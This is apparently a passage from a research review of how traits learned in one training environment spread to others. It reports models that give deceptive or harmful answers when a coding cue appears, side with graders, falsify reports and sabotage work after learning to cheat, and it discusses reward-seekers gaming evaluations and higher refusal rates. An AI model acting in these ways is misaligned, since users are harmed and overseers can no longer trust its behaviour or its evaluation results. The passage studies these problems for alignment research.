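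Dubiński and colleagues' work on mixed data is the most directly relevant to training in many environments. They trained GPT-4o on a blend of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked for them as Python strings. The misaligned answers included harmful advice and deception on subjects unrelated to code.

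Training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation after the insecure code worked better, lowering the rate to 0.41% with the coding cue and about a tenth of that without it. Adding good environments to a mixture can therefore hide a bad trait from general tests without removing it, although enough later training may nearly remove it.

### Rewarding good behaviour in a twentieth of the mixture

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good traits spread too. They used a language model to generate realistic conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. The conversations tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots, many of them busy, to make their lights look brighter before an important visit. The grader's criteria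 favour the least risky plan that would work.

The researchers trained one model on an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with 5% replaced by these conversations, and another on the ordinary mixture with the same amount of compute. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety, honesty and benefit to users, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

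Three further runs changed what was in the 5%:

| Conversations | What the grader rewarded | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health |
| All domains except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental-health evaluations |
| All domains | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant improvement on any of 10 evaluations |

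The health-only run is the strongest evidence that the traits spread. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although the new conversations contained no coding. The original trait rewards had produced significant improvements on seven of the ten evaluations. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations as the main run produced little gain, so the effect came from the trait rewards.

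Part of the change was greater caution. The new model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% after ordinary training. But refusals do not explain most of the improvement. Among cases in which neither model refused, the new model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

These results count against the idea that each environment is a separate niche, because a trait rewarded in a small part of the mixture changed behaviour elsewhere. They do not show that good behaviour is a single trait. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only about 0.1, so a model's score on one is a poor predictor of its scores on the others.

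Another possibility is that the model learned to recognise what graders of its character would want, since a reward-seeker would also do well on evaluations of honesty. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at 16 evaluations based on real user data, which should be harder for the model to recognise as tests. It improved on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. A stronger check would be to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on this model by teaching it that graders dislike honesty and seeing whether it stays honest.

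The traits also persisted to some extent when a prompt discouraged them. Prompting the new model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its average score on health evaluations by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the model with ordinary training. A prompt encouraging careful advice helped both models about equally, so the new model still adapted to instructions.

### What remains of an earlier goal

Developers often train models in stages, so a trait learned in one stage reaches the finished model only if it survives the next. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small networks that move through mazes. Each network earned reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some networks then went through a second stage with a different object. This produced 108 networks with different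 training histories.

Brown and Young then placed each network in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that no network had seen in training. The choices were mostly consistent. In about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two a network would choose more often.

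The networks still valued features of the first object after the second stage, even if the second object shared none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, the networks came to value it more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which a network assigns a value to each feature, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until the object is worth a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. The values are then:

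| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In the second row, learning the black ring goal does not change the old goal. In the third, the cross is already worth 2, so the second stage adds only 2 more, divided between "black" and "cross". The last two rows have the same goals in a different order and end with different values for red and black.

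The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and some to be partly confused with each other. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 networks, including some trained with distracting objects. It predicted the networks' choices better than a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered much less overall than which goals the training included.

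The experiment supports shared traits over both separate niches and strategy churn, because later training added to earlier values instead of replacing them. But a maze network is far simpler than a language model, and this one had no instructions about which goal applied. Brown and Young also trained only one network for each history and never mixed two goals in the same stage. Their result suggests how values might build up across a developer's training stages, but not what happens when a thousand environments contribute to every update.

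### When a trait spreads and when it stays local

Some traits spread a little but stay mostly local. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes its models' habit of comparing things to goblins and gremlins, which grew more common from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for these metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. The remaining third of mentions came from other modes, which The Decoder attributes to a feedback loop in training.

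The table sorts the main results by how far each trait went:

| Trait | How far it spread | Where it stayed local |
|---|---|---|
| Siding with the grader | Many kinds of coding task, and choices about whether to keep a promise or falsify a report | No clear boundary found, though the trend was uncertain on ordinary programming exercises |
| Honesty and caution | Most evaluations, including domains left out of training | No clear boundary found |
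| Values for a goal's features | New objects and later stages of training | Weaker for objects with few features in common |
| Misbehaviour after learning to cheat | Sabotage and other kinds of misbehaviour | Some agent tasks, after safety training on chat |
| Misbehaviour after insecure code, with chat mixed in | Many subjects, once a coding cue was present | Prompts that resembled the code |
| Mentions of goblins | Other personalities, at a low rate | Mostly the Nerdy personality |

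In most cases where a trait stayed local, a cue in the prompt distinguished the setting where the trait had developed, and other training showed or rewarded different behaviour outside that setting. This other training was chat training for the models that had learned to cheat, and helpful conversations for those trained on insecure code. A model can fit both kinds of training only if its behaviour depends on that cue.

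Honesty and caution in health conversations also had an obvious cue, the medical subject, but the rest of the training mixture probably gave the model little reason to behave differently elsewhere. An honest answer seldom loses reward on a mathematics problem. Siding with the grader also rarely reduces reward during training, and the checkpoints that did it most had not been through safety training. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments with different models. A direct test would reward one trait in a few environments, penalise it in a varying number of others, and measure where it appears.

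How far a trait spreads also depends on which situations the network treats as similar. Maze networks extended their goals to objects with similar features, and language models returned to suppressed behaviour when a prompt produced similar internal activity. People may find the similarity hard to see, as when an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought back the character it seemed to forbid. A few tests in unrelated settings can show that a trait has spread, but showing that it is local is harder, because a clean result may only mean that the tests lacked the right cue.
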